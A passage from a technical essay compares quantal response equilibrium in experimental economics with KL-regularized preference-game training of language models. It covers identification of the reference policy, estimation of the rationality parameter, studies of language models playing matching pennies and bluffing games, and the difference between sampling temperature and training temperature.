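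The exponential comes from comparing combinations of choices. Suppose a player faces three separate decisions, in which the better option gains x, y and x + y. The player gains x + y in total by choosing the better option in the first two decisions and the worse one in the last, or by choosing the worse option in the first two and the better one in the last. If the player chooses equally good combinations equally often, the odds of choosing correctly when x + y is at stake must equal the odds for x times the odds for y, and only an exponential rule satisfies this. For example, if the odds are 3 to 1 for a gain of 1, they must be 9 to 1 for a gain of 2 and 27 to 1 for a gain of 3.

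This gives the logit formula a better justification than convenience. It also makes the formula easier to reject, because λ can no longer vary between games. Sandomirskiy and colleagues note that a fixed λ was rejected in the matching pennies experiment.

### A reference policy for any language model

The preference game has a similar freedom if nobody says what the reference policy is. Take any policy π that gives every answer some probability, and any temperature τ above zero. Work out each answer's win rate against π and define the reference as

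μ(y) ∝ π(y) exp(−P(y ≻ π)/τ)

The fixed-point formula multiplies this reference by exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ). The two exponentials cancel and leave π(y), so π satisfies the formula. Munos and colleagues proved that the formula has only one solution, so π is the regularized equilibrium for that μ and τ.

We can check this with the earlier example, in which 70 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a policy that gives A only 10 per cent of the time. Against this policy, A's win rate is 0.68 and B's is 0.48. At τ = 0.1, the constructed reference has odds of (1/9) exp(−0.2/0.1), or 0.015, for A, so it gives A about 1.5 per cent of the time. Training multiplies those odds by exp(2), or 7.4, which restores the policy's odds of 1 to 9. The required reference gives A 8.3 per cent of the time at τ = 1, and about once in 4.4 billion answers at τ = 0.01.

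For any temperature τ, we can therefore choose a reference policy μ that makes a model giving the less popular answer nine times in ten an exact regularized equilibrium. We learn nothing about a model's behavior from the claim that its policy is a regularized equilibrium unless we know μ as well as τ.

Specifying μ alone restricts the possible equilibria to a curve, as in the logit model, because log(π(y)/μ(y)) must rise linearly with the win rate. In the earlier three-answer cycle, suppose the reference gives A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, and a trained model gives A 50 per cent, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. No temperature can produce this model, because C has doubled its share and A has lost some, even though C's win rate against the model is 46.7 per cent and A's is 48.3 per cent.

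All this assumes that we know the preference model too. If we do not, we can work backward from π, μ and τ and set

P(y ≻ y') = ½ + τ [log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y')/μ(y'))]

These preferences make π the equilibrium, provided that τ is small enough to keep every preference probability between 0 and 1. If the reference model gives A 10 per cent of the time and training at τ = 0.1 lowers this to 5 per cent, the formula implies that 42.5 per cent of people prefer A. That inference is fair if training reached the equilibrium, but it can't be used as evidence that training did so, because it assumes it.

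Comparisons across games also help here. Suppose a company trains three models from the same undisclosed reference at the same undisclosed τ, for groups in which 60, 70 and 80 per cent of people prefer A. At equilibrium, the log odds of A must rise by the same amount from each model to the next. Models that give A 23, 45 and 69 per cent of the time fit this pattern. If the third model gave A only 50 per cent of the time, at least one of the three would not be at equilibrium.

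### Why the parallel is only an analogy

In both results, an unspecified term absorbs whatever the payoffs don't explain. But the theorem of Haile and colleagues requires disturbances with mean zero for every action, and a non-uniform reference violates this. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) states that the hidden payoffs behind the logit rule can all have mean zero. The reference adds τ log μ(y) to the mean for each answer y. In the example at τ = 0.1, this puts A's mean 0.42 below B's, which more than cancels A's 0.20 advantage in win rate.

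Goeree and colleagues remark that fitting any behavior would be trivial without the zero-average requirement, since one could make a bad action's disturbance high on average. The difficult part of the theorem is fitting the behavior without doing this. The reference construction is closer to a 1994 result by Steven Berry, which Haile and colleagues contrast with their own. Berry fixed the distribution of the disturbances and showed that any choice probabilities can be reproduced by some set of average payoffs, whereas Haile and colleagues fix the average payoffs and vary the distribution.

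The remedies differ too. Assuming i.i.d. disturbances restores some content to QRE in the laboratory, but it doesn't help here, because the disturbances behind the logit rule are already i.i.d. before the reference shifts them. Knowing μ does restore content. An economist cannot observe a subject's disturbances, but a designer who has kept the starting model can compute μ(y) for any answer. An outsider who can only sample from the finished model has to trust the designer about the reference.

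### When the better answer is less common

With a uniform reference, the regularized equilibrium satisfies all four conditions for regular QRE. An answer with a higher win rate is then always more common, so a policy that gives A 10 per cent of the time cannot be an equilibrium at any temperature.

With any other reference, three of the conditions still hold, as long as the reference gives every answer some probability. Monotonicity fails because, when two answers have close enough win rates, the one to which the reference gives more probability is more common even if its win rate is lower.

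The equilibrium also depends on how the responses are labelled, which it could not do if the disturbances were interchangeable. Suppose the reference gives A 10 per cent of the time and τ = 0.1. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, the equilibrium gives A 45 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent prefer B instead, it gives B 98.5 per cent of the time, where interchangeable disturbances would require 45 per cent.

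Monotonicity is again the only condition that fails among those Sandomirskiy and colleagues use to derive the logit formula. Bracketing still holds if the reference policy answers two separate prompts independently, because both the win rates and the KL penalties then add up across prompts. The game still treats both players alike, since they share the same reference policy.

Goeree and colleagues describe a failure of monotonicity as a weak form of "anti-rationality". That is a reasonable objection to a theory of people trying to earn money, but a designer who uses a KL penalty accepts such failures on purpose. As a result, people who see the model give B more often than A cannot conclude that raters preferred B.

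## Estimating and testing the rationality parameter

A designer sets τ, but an economist has to infer λ from people's choices. The usual estimate is the value of λ that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose one option's payoff is 2 units higher than another's, and people choose it 73 per cent of the time. Under the logit rule, the odds of choosing the better option are exp(2λ). The observed odds are about 2.7, so λ is about 0.5.

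With several decisions, one λ rarely matches every frequency. The economist then picks the λ that maximizes the log-likelihood

log L(λ) = Σ n_j log p_j(λ)

Here n_j is the number of times players chose action j, and p_j(λ) is the probability the model assigns to it. The sum covers every action of every player. A model scores badly if it assigns a low probability to an action that players often choose.

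In a game, p_j(λ) also depends on how the opponents play. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) compares two ways of handling this. The full method solves for the logit equilibrium at each λ and keeps the λ with the highest likelihood. The shortcut computes each action's average payoff against the opponents' observed choices, treats those averages as fixed, and fits a logit rule to them without solving for an equilibrium.

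The argument for the shortcut is that players in a QRE have correct beliefs, so with enough data the observed frequencies are also the players' beliefs. The two methods give the same λ if the observed frequencies lie exactly on the game's curve of logit equilibria, which is rare in real data.

### One game, two fitted curves

In 2008 Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published an experiment with twelve games of the matching pennies type. Bland and Turocy work through the first game. The table lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

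| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Let p be the probability of up and q the probability of left. Up pays the row player 11q − 10 more than down, and left pays the column player 1 − 11p more than right. The logit equilibrium therefore solves

p = σ(λ(11q − 10))

q = σ(λ(1 − 11p))

where σ is the logistic function. The shortcut replaces q and p on the right-hand sides with the observed frequencies, 0.690 and 0.079. The payoff differences become −2.41 and 0.131, whatever λ is, and each player's choice becomes a separate decision problem. The estimates of λ below are Bland and Turocy's, and the fitted frequencies follow from the equations.

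| | λ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | – | 7.9% | 69.0% |
| Nash equilibrium | – | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Full method | 1.229 | 4% | 67% |
| Shortcut | 1.074 | 7% | 54% |

The shortcut's prediction for the column players is off by 15 percentage points. Given the row players' observed choices, the expected payoff from left is only 0.131 higher than from right, so matching the column players' choices would require a λ of about 6. At that value, the row players would practically never choose up. In the full equilibrium, row players choose up less often than they did in the data, which makes left more attractive and keeps its frequency at 67 per cent.

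As λ grows, the full method's curve approaches the Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomize, while the shortcut's curve approaches an outcome in which the row player always chooses down and the column player always chooses left.

In this game, the shortcut's fitted frequencies are themselves a logit equilibrium, but at a λ of about 0.62, not 1.074. Bland and Turocy prove that this happens in any two-by-two game with a constant total payoff if the two curves cross somewhere other than at an even split or a Nash equilibrium. All of Selten and Chmura's games have the payoff property behind the result. Estimates of λ from the two methods are therefore not comparable, even when they describe the same behavior.

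### Zero and infinity from the same data

With payoffs held fixed, the slope of the average log-likelihood in λ equals what the players earned minus what the fitted logit rule would have earned. The shortcut's best λ is the one at which these two amounts are equal. If the players together earned less than they would have by choosing uniformly at random, the best estimate is zero.

This happened in the experiment by Jack Ochs in which the row player's prize for up-left is four times the prize for down-right. In the last four rounds, players chose up 45.5 per cent of the time and left 28.5 per cent, not far from the Nash frequencies of 50 and 20. For those rounds, the full method estimates λ as infinite, as McKelvey and Palfrey did in 1995, and the shortcut estimates it as zero. For rounds 33 to 48, the two estimates were close, at 3.31 and 3.34.

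Neither estimate, infinity or zero, should be taken at face value. Given how the other side played, up was worth about 60 per cent more than down, and left won more often than right. Both sides therefore chose their worse action more often than their better one, which is inconsistent with perfect rationality. The full method returns infinity because up is played more than half the time in every logit equilibrium of this game, and the point on the equilibrium curve closest to the data is its limit as the rationality parameter goes to infinity. The shortcut returns zero whenever up is played less than half the time, however close play is to the Nash equilibrium.

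The likelihood can also have two peaks in games like this one, so a search that starts in the wrong place may settle on the lower peak. In games with several equilibria, the logit equilibria can form separate curves, and researchers usually follow only the curve that starts at λ = 0.

The shortcut can also make λ appear to differ between treatments when it is the same. Bland and Turocy simulated two versions of a two-bidder sealed-bid auction, one in which bidders had slightly higher values for the object. The simulated bidders played the exact logit equilibrium with λ = 16 in both versions, and each version had 200 samples. The full method's median estimates were 16.1 with low values and 16.2 with high values, while the shortcut's were 12.9 and 15.0. A researcher using the shortcut might wrongly conclude that people bid more carelessly for less valuable objects. The direction of the error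 depends on the game, and Bland and Turocy construct other games in which the shortcut makes people look more precise than they are.

Bland and Turocy conclude that computing time, the usual excuse for the shortcut, rarely if ever justifies it in two-player games. They solved a two-bidder auction with 50 possible values and 100 possible bids for each value in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer.

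### Tests that leave the noise unspecified

Estimating λ does not test the model, because some value of λ always fits best, even if it fits poorly. Quantal response with unrestricted noise can fit any single game, so a test of quantal response in general has to compare behavior across games.

One such test follows from a short argument. Suppose a player faces games g and h, and the hidden disturbances have the same distribution in both. For any particular draw of the disturbances, the player picks the action with the highest total in each game. Swapping the two picks between the games therefore cannot raise the combined total. The disturbances appear on both sides of that comparison and cancel. Averaging over all draws leaves

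Σ (p_j^g − p_j^h)(u_j^g − u_j^h) ≥ 0

where p_j^g is the probability of action j in game g and u_j^g is its expected payoff there. With two actions, this means that an action cannot become less common when its advantage over the other one grows. The inequality holds for any distribution of disturbances, logit or not. Similar inequalities apply to longer chains of games.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum built a statistical test on inequalities of this kind. They did not assume a particular distribution for the disturbances, but they did assume that people value money in proportion to its amount. Risk-averse people can therefore violate the inequalities even if their choices follow QRE exactly.

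Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop both assumptions. They prove that an experimenter who varies the prizes enough can recover each player's utility function and error distribution without assuming a shape for either, provided that neither changes between games. The estimates don't use all the information in the data, and the remainder can be used to test QRE. In simulations where the players followed a QRE but the researcher assumed the wrong utility function or error distribution, a test meant to reject a true model 5 per cent of the time could reject it more than 90 per cent of the time.

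They then ran a laboratory version of matching pennies in which one prize for each player varied and the other payoffs stayed at 8 or 16. The data strongly rejected the logit rule. The estimated distribution had more very small and very large errors than the logit rule allows, and fewer in between. A group of logit choosers with different values of λ would produce roughly that pattern, so the result does not rule out a logit rule for each person. The average error was also not zero, because people tended to pick whichever action was at the top of the screen, a habit unrelated to payoffs.

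The test rejected quantal response for 70 per cent of participants under the conventional assumptions, and for 30 per cent when it allowed flexible utility and noise. Part of that drop is expected, because a more flexible model is harder to reject. But in simulations, the flexible test still rejected quantal response nearly every time for players who followed a different model, level-k reasoning.

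The results also bear on the risk-aversion explanation for matching pennies. Under the logit rule, the data were clearly inconsistent with the assumption that people value money in proportion to its amount. When Hoelzemann and colleagues let the noise take any shape, a curved utility function fit about as well as a straight one, although there were signs of risk aversion at higher payoffs. Some of the risk aversion that economists estimate alongside a logit rule may therefore result from assuming the wrong kind of noise.

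### Predicting games the model has not seen

A model with more parameters nearly always fits better, so fit is a poor way to choose between models. In *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) compared models on data not used to fit them. They combined ten published datasets, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They divided the games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine, and measured the likelihood of the choices in the tenth. They did this for each part in turn and repeated the procedure with ten different divisions.

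QRE was one of five models. In the level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, apart from occasional errors. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player replies to a mixture of all the lower levels. In noisy introspection, players reason about one another's reasoning, with more noise at every step. Quantal level-k keeps the levels but replaces best replies with logit choices, and level-2 players can misjudge how precisely level-1 players choose.

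Quantal level-k predicted the combined data best. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy, which have no logit errors, also beat QRE, so QRE ranked fourth or fifth of the five models. Results on the individual datasets were more mixed, and QRE beat level-k and cognitive hierarchy in about half of them. Nash equilibrium with a fixed rate of random errors predicted the combined data worse than all five models. Without those errors it could not have been scored, because in 82 per cent of the games people took actions that no Nash equilibrium uses.

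Quantal level-k has five parameters and QRE has one, but extra parameters improve predictions on unseen games only if they capture real patterns in how people play. QRE is the only one of the five models in which players have correct beliefs, so its low rank is evidence against that assumption. Adding logit choices to level-k improved its predictions, which supports the logit part of the theory.

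This evidence has two limits. The datasets record people playing games they have no experience with, when they are least likely to have correct beliefs, so QRE might rank higher among people who have had time to learn. The winning model's success also does not mean that people reason in levels. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that its fitted parameters did not match their intended meaning, and a simpler model with the same two ingredients predicted better.

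### Measuring beliefs directly

Choices alone cannot show whether a person responds carelessly to correct beliefs or carefully to unstable ones. Friedman and Ward (2024), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, therefore asked people for their beliefs. The experiment used six versions of matching pennies in which the row player wins X points for up-left and 20 for down-right, with X equal to 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1. The column player always wins 20 points, for up-right or down-left. Each point was a 1 per cent chance of winning $10.

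The 164 participants, undergraduates at Columbia and Barnard, first played each game twice. In a second stage, 110 of them played each game five more times against choices recorded in the first stage. Before each choice they stated the probability that a random first-stage opponent had taken a particular action, and an accurate answer raised their chance of winning $5. Nobody received feedback until the end, so they had no new information between statements.

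Their beliefs still varied, with the gap between a person's highest and lowest answer for the same game averaging 25 percentage points for row players and 21 for column players. Removing each person's trend over time reduced the gaps only to 21 and 18 points. People were not just entering numbers carelessly, because column players' choices changed with their stated beliefs. When a column player's stated belief rose by one point, the probability of choosing the action it favored rose by 0.4 to 1 point, even far from 50 percent, where a small change in belief does not alter which action is better.

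Friedman and Ward compared the two kinds of noise by switching off one at a time. In one calculation, each person always held their median belief for the game and chose noisily. In the other, each person held the beliefs they had stated and always chose the best reply. With noisy choices alone, the predictions missed people's actual frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points for row players and 13 for column players. With noisy beliefs alone, they missed by 11 and 16 points, while predicting even odds for everyone missed by 36 and 41. Four column players who nearly always chose the worse action account for the column players' larger error under noisy beliefs.

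Each half of QRE can then be checked separately. Column players chose the action that was better given their stated beliefs more often than the other, and did so more often as its advantage grew, as quantal response requires. QRE also requires accurate beliefs. Their beliefs moved in the right direction from game to game, but column players greatly overestimated how strongly the row player's prize would attract row players.

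The first-stage frequencies in Friedman and Ward's 2019 draft show the effect on play. With X = 40, row players chose up 42 per cent of the time, so left would have won 58 per cent of the time for a column player, but column players chose it only 25 per cent of the time. With X = 10, left would have won 49 per cent of the time, and column players chose it 66 per cent of the time. Column players chose left far more often when it was less rewarding, which violates the inequality for structural QRE. They were responding to how they expected row players to choose rather than to how row players actually chose. The nine-point difference between the row players' frequencies could be chance, but in that case column players had no reason in their payoffs to change.

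Unmeasured noise in beliefs also distorts estimates of λ. Friedman and Ward imagine a game in which each player chooses the better action 60 per cent of the time, partly because their beliefs are unstable. They then suppose that people offered the same average payoffs without an opponent choose the better action 95 per cent of the time. To fit the second case, the logit rule needs a λ about seven times as high. A λ estimated from the game would therefore badly underestimate how strongly people respond to payoffs they are sure of. Using data from several earlier studies, Friedman found that a model with noise only in beliefs did about as well as the logit equilibrium within games of similar scale, and predicted better across games of different scale.

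Asking row players to state their beliefs changed how they played, while column players changed little. With X = 5, row players chose up 40 per cent of the time in the first stage and 61 per cent in the second, when they had to state their beliefs. A control group that played both stages without stating beliefs showed no such shift.

### Estimating τ from a trained model

Several of these difficulties disappear for a language model trained on a preference game. The opponent in the fixed-point formula is the policy itself, so there are no beliefs to measure. The designer knows μ and has set τ. The designer can also compute the probability of any answer directly, even one the model would give once in a billion samples, whereas an economist needs many repeated choices to estimate one frequency.

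At equilibrium, log(π(y)/μ(y)) rises linearly with an answer's win rate. To test this, we can draw answers from the trained model, estimate each one's win rate against other draws, and plot the log ratio against the win rate. The points for each prompt should lie on a straight line with slope 1/τ. The slope should be the same for every prompt, although the intercept varies, just as a single λ should have fitted every version of matching pennies.

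This is Bland and Turocy's shortcut, with sampled answers in place of observed frequencies. The shortcut misleads when behavior is off the equilibrium curve and someone reads the fitted value as a measure of rationality. This matters less here because a designer already knows τ and only has to check whether the line has the right slope. If the relation holds exactly for every answer that the reference can give, the policy must be π*, because the equilibrium is unique. The full method is infeasible for text anyway. Wright and Leyton-Brown had to leave out one dataset because its games had between 200 and 800 actions per player, far fewer than the number of possible answers to a prompt.

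If the slope is wrong, finding the reason is harder. In the game where 70 per cent of people prefer A and the reference gives A 10 per cent of the time, ten steps of Nash-MD at τ = 0.1 produce a policy that gives A 29 per cent of the time. Its log-odds have risen by 1.30 and the win rates differ by 0.2, so the slope implies a τ of 0.15. With two answers, unfinished training can't be distinguished from finished training at a higher temperature. With three or more, the points may also deviate from a straight line, which a change in temperature alone would not cause.

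Errors in the preference model can look the same. Suppose the model predicts that people prefer A 60 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 70. Perfect training at τ = 0.1 gives A 23 per cent of the time. If we measure win rates by asking people, we estimate τ from the slope as 0.2, whereas using the preference model from training gives the correct value of 0.1. A designer should check convergence with the preference model used in training, and compare that model with people separately.

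The check needs more comparisons at lower temperatures. At τ = 0.1, a difference of one nat in log(π(y)/μ(y)) corresponds to 10 percentage points of win rate, and measuring a win rate that precisely takes about 100 yes-or-no comparisons. At τ = 0.008, the value used for the summarizer, it corresponds to 0.8 points, which takes about 15,000 comparisons for a single answer. A preference model that outputs probabilities needs fewer because it avoids the randomness of individual votes.

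The number of possible answers remains the hardest problem. Answers sampled from the trained model are the ones it already favors. If the model almost never gives an excellent answer because training missed it, the sample will not include that answer, and the rest can still lie on a perfect line. The designer can add answers from the reference, other models or human writers, since the formula has to hold for those too. One answer clearly off the line shows that the model has not reached the equilibrium, but the designer cannot in practice test enough answers to confirm that it has.

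## Language models as players, and the effect of sampling temperature

Researchers have also used finished language models as experimental subjects, by describing a game in the prompt and recording which action the model picks. The results of two 2026 studies can be compared with quantal response. They depend partly on the sampling temperature T, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. T and τ have different effects on a regularized equilibrium, though they are easy to confuse.

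### Six models play matching pennies

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) used a version of matching pennies in which one of the row player's prizes varies. The table gives payoffs in multiples of a base prize, with the row player's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8 and the hypothetical base prize to $10, $100 or $1,000. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses top with probability 1/2 for every k, and the column player chooses left with probability 1/k.

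Three of the models have public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt described a single choice against "another participant" and listed the payoffs, without asking the model to randomize or to maximize its earnings. Letters such as J and F stood for the actions, and Foster varied the letters and their order across 12 versions of each prompt. Each decision took place in a new conversation. The table shows the models' choices after reasoning, at T = 1 or the provider's default.

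| | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |

All six models went for the large prize, as 96 per cent of people did in the experiment from which Foster took the game. A logit equilibrium also predicts that row players will choose top more than half the time, but it fits these figures poorly. If the column player chooses left with probability q, top earns the row player kq − 1 base prizes more than bottom. If Gemma 4 plays a copy of itself at k = 8, this difference is only 0.18 base prizes. Choosing top 99.7 per cent of the time then requires a λ of about 33, whereas the model's choices as column player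 imply a λ of about 1.8.

Gemini and Qwen3.8 are further from quantal response. As column players, they almost never choose left, so a row player facing either of them would earn more from bottom. Yet as row players, both choose top about 99 per cent of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium between copies of the same model, the model could not choose the worse action more often than the better one. The prompt did not say that the opponent was a copy, but the models' explanations were inconsistent too. In most of the replies that Foster read, Gemini as row player expected the opponent to choose left often enough to make top worthwhile. As column player, it expected the opponent to go for the large prize, and so chose right.

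Multiplying the base prize by ten changed no model's average choice frequency by more than 4.4 percentage points, whereas a fixed λ per dollar would predict a large change. The models resemble the people in the earlier matching pennies experiment in this respect, although the models' prizes were hypothetical.

### Choices that depend on letters and order

A model can average near 50 per cent without randomizing. At k = 2, Gemma 4 as row player chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies after reasoning. Its average was 50 per cent only because Foster listed each action first equally often. Nemotron chose left 47 per cent of the time for the same reason: as column player, it chose the first-listed action in 95.5 per cent of its replies.

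The letters mattered most when models answered without reasoning. With k = 8 and a base prize of $100, Gemma 4 as column player chose left 97.5 per cent of the time when the letter for left was Q. When the letter was F, it chose left 2.5 or 10 per cent of the time, depending on the order. Fitting λ to the pooled choices would count these differences as noise, although the model's answer to any one prompt is often nearly certain.

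The models often worked out the correct mixture and then did not use it. In a sample of 68 replies that Foster read, all 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8 computed the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. Gemma 4 wrote in one reply that the equilibrium amounted to flipping a coin, but chose top because it had to pick something.

### Choosing with a prescribed probability

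Foster removed the opponent and the prizes to test whether models can randomize at all. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability, between 1 and 99 per cent, and the other letter the rest of the time.

When the instructions gave two letters unequal probabilities, the models almost always chose the more likely one. Claude Haiku and Gemini never chose the less likely letter after reasoning, and GPT-6 Luna chose it in 6 of 960 replies, compared with about 166 if it had followed the instructions. When the models could see their earlier choices, most of them alternated between the letters or filled a quota for each. When told to choose each letter with probability one half, Gemma 4 chose each exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences.

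Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with prescribed probabilities, all six used it in more than 99 per cent of decisions. Their average errors, which had been 15 to 19 percentage points, fell to between 0.9 and 3.0, about what chance alone would produce.

The same tool helped less in matching pennies, because some models did not use it. Claude Haiku used it almost every time, and its average distance from the equilibrium frequencies fell from 17.3 to 2.2 points. Gemma 4 used it in only 7 per cent of decisions when k was 4 or 8, and still chose top at least 96 per cent of the time. Access to random numbers therefore enabled models to carry out a mixed strategy but did not correct a failure to choose one.

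### Higher temperature moves choices toward one half

Foster varied the sampling temperature for the three models with public weights when they answered immediately. A one-letter answer is a single token, and sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. A higher T therefore brings the odds between two letters closer to even, whatever the payoffs are.

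With k = 8, Gemma 4 chose left 28.1 per cent of the time at T = 0.25 and 31.7 per cent at T = 1.5, which is farther from the equilibrium value of 12.5 per cent. The rate dipped to 26.7 per cent at T = 0.5. Qwen3.8 and Nemotron started above one half and moved down toward it as T rose. For a row player, the equilibrium is one half, so moving toward one half can look like better play.

Gemma 4's average changed little because, on most prompts, one answer had a probability close to 1. If the probability of left had been 28.1 per cent on every prompt at T = 0.25, the average at T = 1.5 would have been about 46 per cent. This is another reason not to infer a model's randomness from its average choices over many prompts.

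### An audit of fitted λ values

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted λ to the choices of language models in two games. They released their first results in March 2026 and later corrected many of them after checking the transcripts. The data covered seven models and 1,855 games, including games that they did not use to estimate λ.

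In one of the two games, called Strategic Claim, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. Each player also sets a threshold for challenging the other's claim. A higher claim earns more, but a player who is caught bluffing loses points.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed a Nash equilibrium of this game, but they estimated λ without solving for a quantal response equilibrium. They gave each possible claim a payoff from a fixed formula and chose the λ between 0 and 5 that made the models' claims most probable. The formula includes a guess about how often the opponent will challenge, which starts at 40 per cent and changes between rounds by a preset rule. It also counts the claimed number as part of the payoff, which the game did not do. They therefore describe λ as a summary of how sharply choices follow this formula, not as a measure of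 rationality.

For the five models with usable data, λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. Yet GPT-4o-mini bluffed the least, in 11 per cent of the rounds in which its number was 3 or lower. For games left out of the fitting, the researchers predicted only whether a model with a low number would bluff. A rule that ignored the payoffs and used each model's overall bluffing rate predicted this better than the logit rule for all five models. For GPT-4o-mini, the logit rule did no better than a coin toss.

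The other game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. All six models with usable data had an estimated λ of zero, although they cooperated in most rounds and so were not choosing at random. Defecting has the higher payoff in the formula when the partner is expected to cooperate, so the best fit for a model that nearly always cooperates is the lowest λ allowed.

Some of the original results came from missing answers. The researchers had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2 Thinking often used them all on hidden reasoning before answering. The software recorded each empty reply as a decision to defect, and these replies made up 78 per cent of the model's moves in the prisoner's dilemma. The first version of the study had reported a λ of 1.10 for those moves.

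The wording of the prompt also changed how often GPT-4o-mini bluffed. It bluffed 8 per cent of the time when the prompt described Strategic Claim as a story about bluffing, and 65 to 67 per cent under two plainer descriptions of the same rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 per cent of the time under all three descriptions.

### Why such data cannot separate λ from T

Suppose a model answers with one token, and its log-odds of choosing one action over another are λ times the payoff difference. Sampling at temperature T divides those log-odds by T, so the choice probabilities depend on λ and T only through λ/T. A model with λ = 1 sampled at T = 1 has the same choice probabilities as a model with λ = 0.5 sampled at T = 0.5.

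Knowing T would solve this problem in the simplest case. But if a model reasons before it answers, T affects every token of the reasoning, and the provider may also apply other sampling settings. Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected all their main data at T = 1. They warn that the fitted λ mixes the model's preferences with the provider's sampling, and say that separating the two would require the model's token probabilities. They also ran ten games at each of four temperatures with Claude Haiku 4.5, but the bluffing rates showed no clear trend, and the sample was too small to settle whether temperature affects bluffing.

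*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) asked language models which of two boxes a ball had come from, fitted a logit curve to the answers, and interpreted its slope as rationality. The answers became more random as the sampling temperature T rose from 0 to 1. Raising the temperature would therefore make the same model seem less rational, even though the setting has nothing to do with how the model weighs evidence.

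The logit shape is also weak evidence here, because a language model always turns its internal scores into token probabilities with a logit rule. An experiment can instead test whether those scores rise in proportion to the payoffs.

### What T does to a regularized equilibrium

Now suppose that training has reached the regularized equilibrium π* exactly, and that a user samples whole answers at temperature T. The probability of each answer becomes

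π_T(y) ∝ π*(y)^(1/T) = μ(y)^(1/T) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/(τT))

The exponential term is the same as if the model had been trained at temperature τT. But sampling at temperature T also raises the reference probability to the power 1/T, so lowering T amplifies differences in the reference probabilities as well as the effect of people's preferences, whereas lowering τ amplifies only the effect of people's preferences.

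In the two-answer example, 70 per cent of people prefer A, the reference gives A 10 per cent of the time, and τ = 0.1. The table shows A's probability when we change one temperature and hold the other fixed.

| | Toward zero | Halved | Unchanged | Doubled | Toward infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training temperature τ | 100% | 86% | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Sampling temperature T | 0% | 40% | 45% | 48% | 50% |

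Lowering T makes the most likely answer more common. At τ = 0.1 that answer is B, which 70 per cent of people reject, and as T falls to zero the model comes to give it every time. If the designer had trained the model at τ = 0.05, A would have been the more likely answer, and lowering T would have made A more common. Raising T moves the model toward an even split, whereas raising τ moves it toward the reference.

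Lowering T can also undo the benefit of training. At T = 1 the model beats its reference in 57 per cent of comparisons. Below T ≈ 0.09 it gives A less often than the reference, and as T approaches zero its win rate against the reference falls to 48 per cent. Kang's "temperature zero" rule avoids this problem because it ranks answers by win rate or fitted reward, and so picks A.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study distributions of the form μ(y)^α exp(βr(y)), where r is a reward and designers can choose α and β separately. Changing the sampling temperature multiplies both α and β by the same factor. They prove that raising α has the same effect as adding a reward for answers that the reference already favors. In the preference game, sampling at temperature T is therefore equivalent to adding τ(1 − T) log μ(y) to each answer's win rate and multiplying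 the KL penalty's weight, τ, by T. In the example with T = 0.5, this gives B a bonus of 11 percentage points over A.

### Why a uniform reference does not solve the problem

If the reference is uniform, raising it to a power leaves it uniform. With two answers, sampling at temperature T then gives exactly the equilibrium for a training temperature of τT. With three or more answers it generally does not, because the formula still uses win rates against π*, while the equilibrium at τT would use win rates against the new policy.

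In the earlier cycle, 90 per cent of people prefer A to C, 60 per cent prefer B to A, and 60 per cent prefer C to B. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the model at equilibrium gives A 39 per cent of the time, B 48 per cent and C 13 per cent. Halving τ changes these figures to 30, 58 and 11 per cent, while halving T instead changes them to 37, 58 and 4 per cent. Halving T makes C too rare because the formula does not adjust for the greater frequency of B, which C beats. As T falls to zero, the model always gives B and loses to C in 60 per cent of comparisons.

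The difference is larger when the reference is not uniform. In the symmetric cycle where the reference gives A 80 per cent of the time, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives A 63 per cent of the time. Halving τ lowers this to 45 per cent, while halving T instead raises it to 81 per cent.

Someone who wants a different τ without retraining has to use the reference model as well. For an ordinary reward, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that

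π_new(y) ∝ μ(y) (π(y)/μ(y))^w

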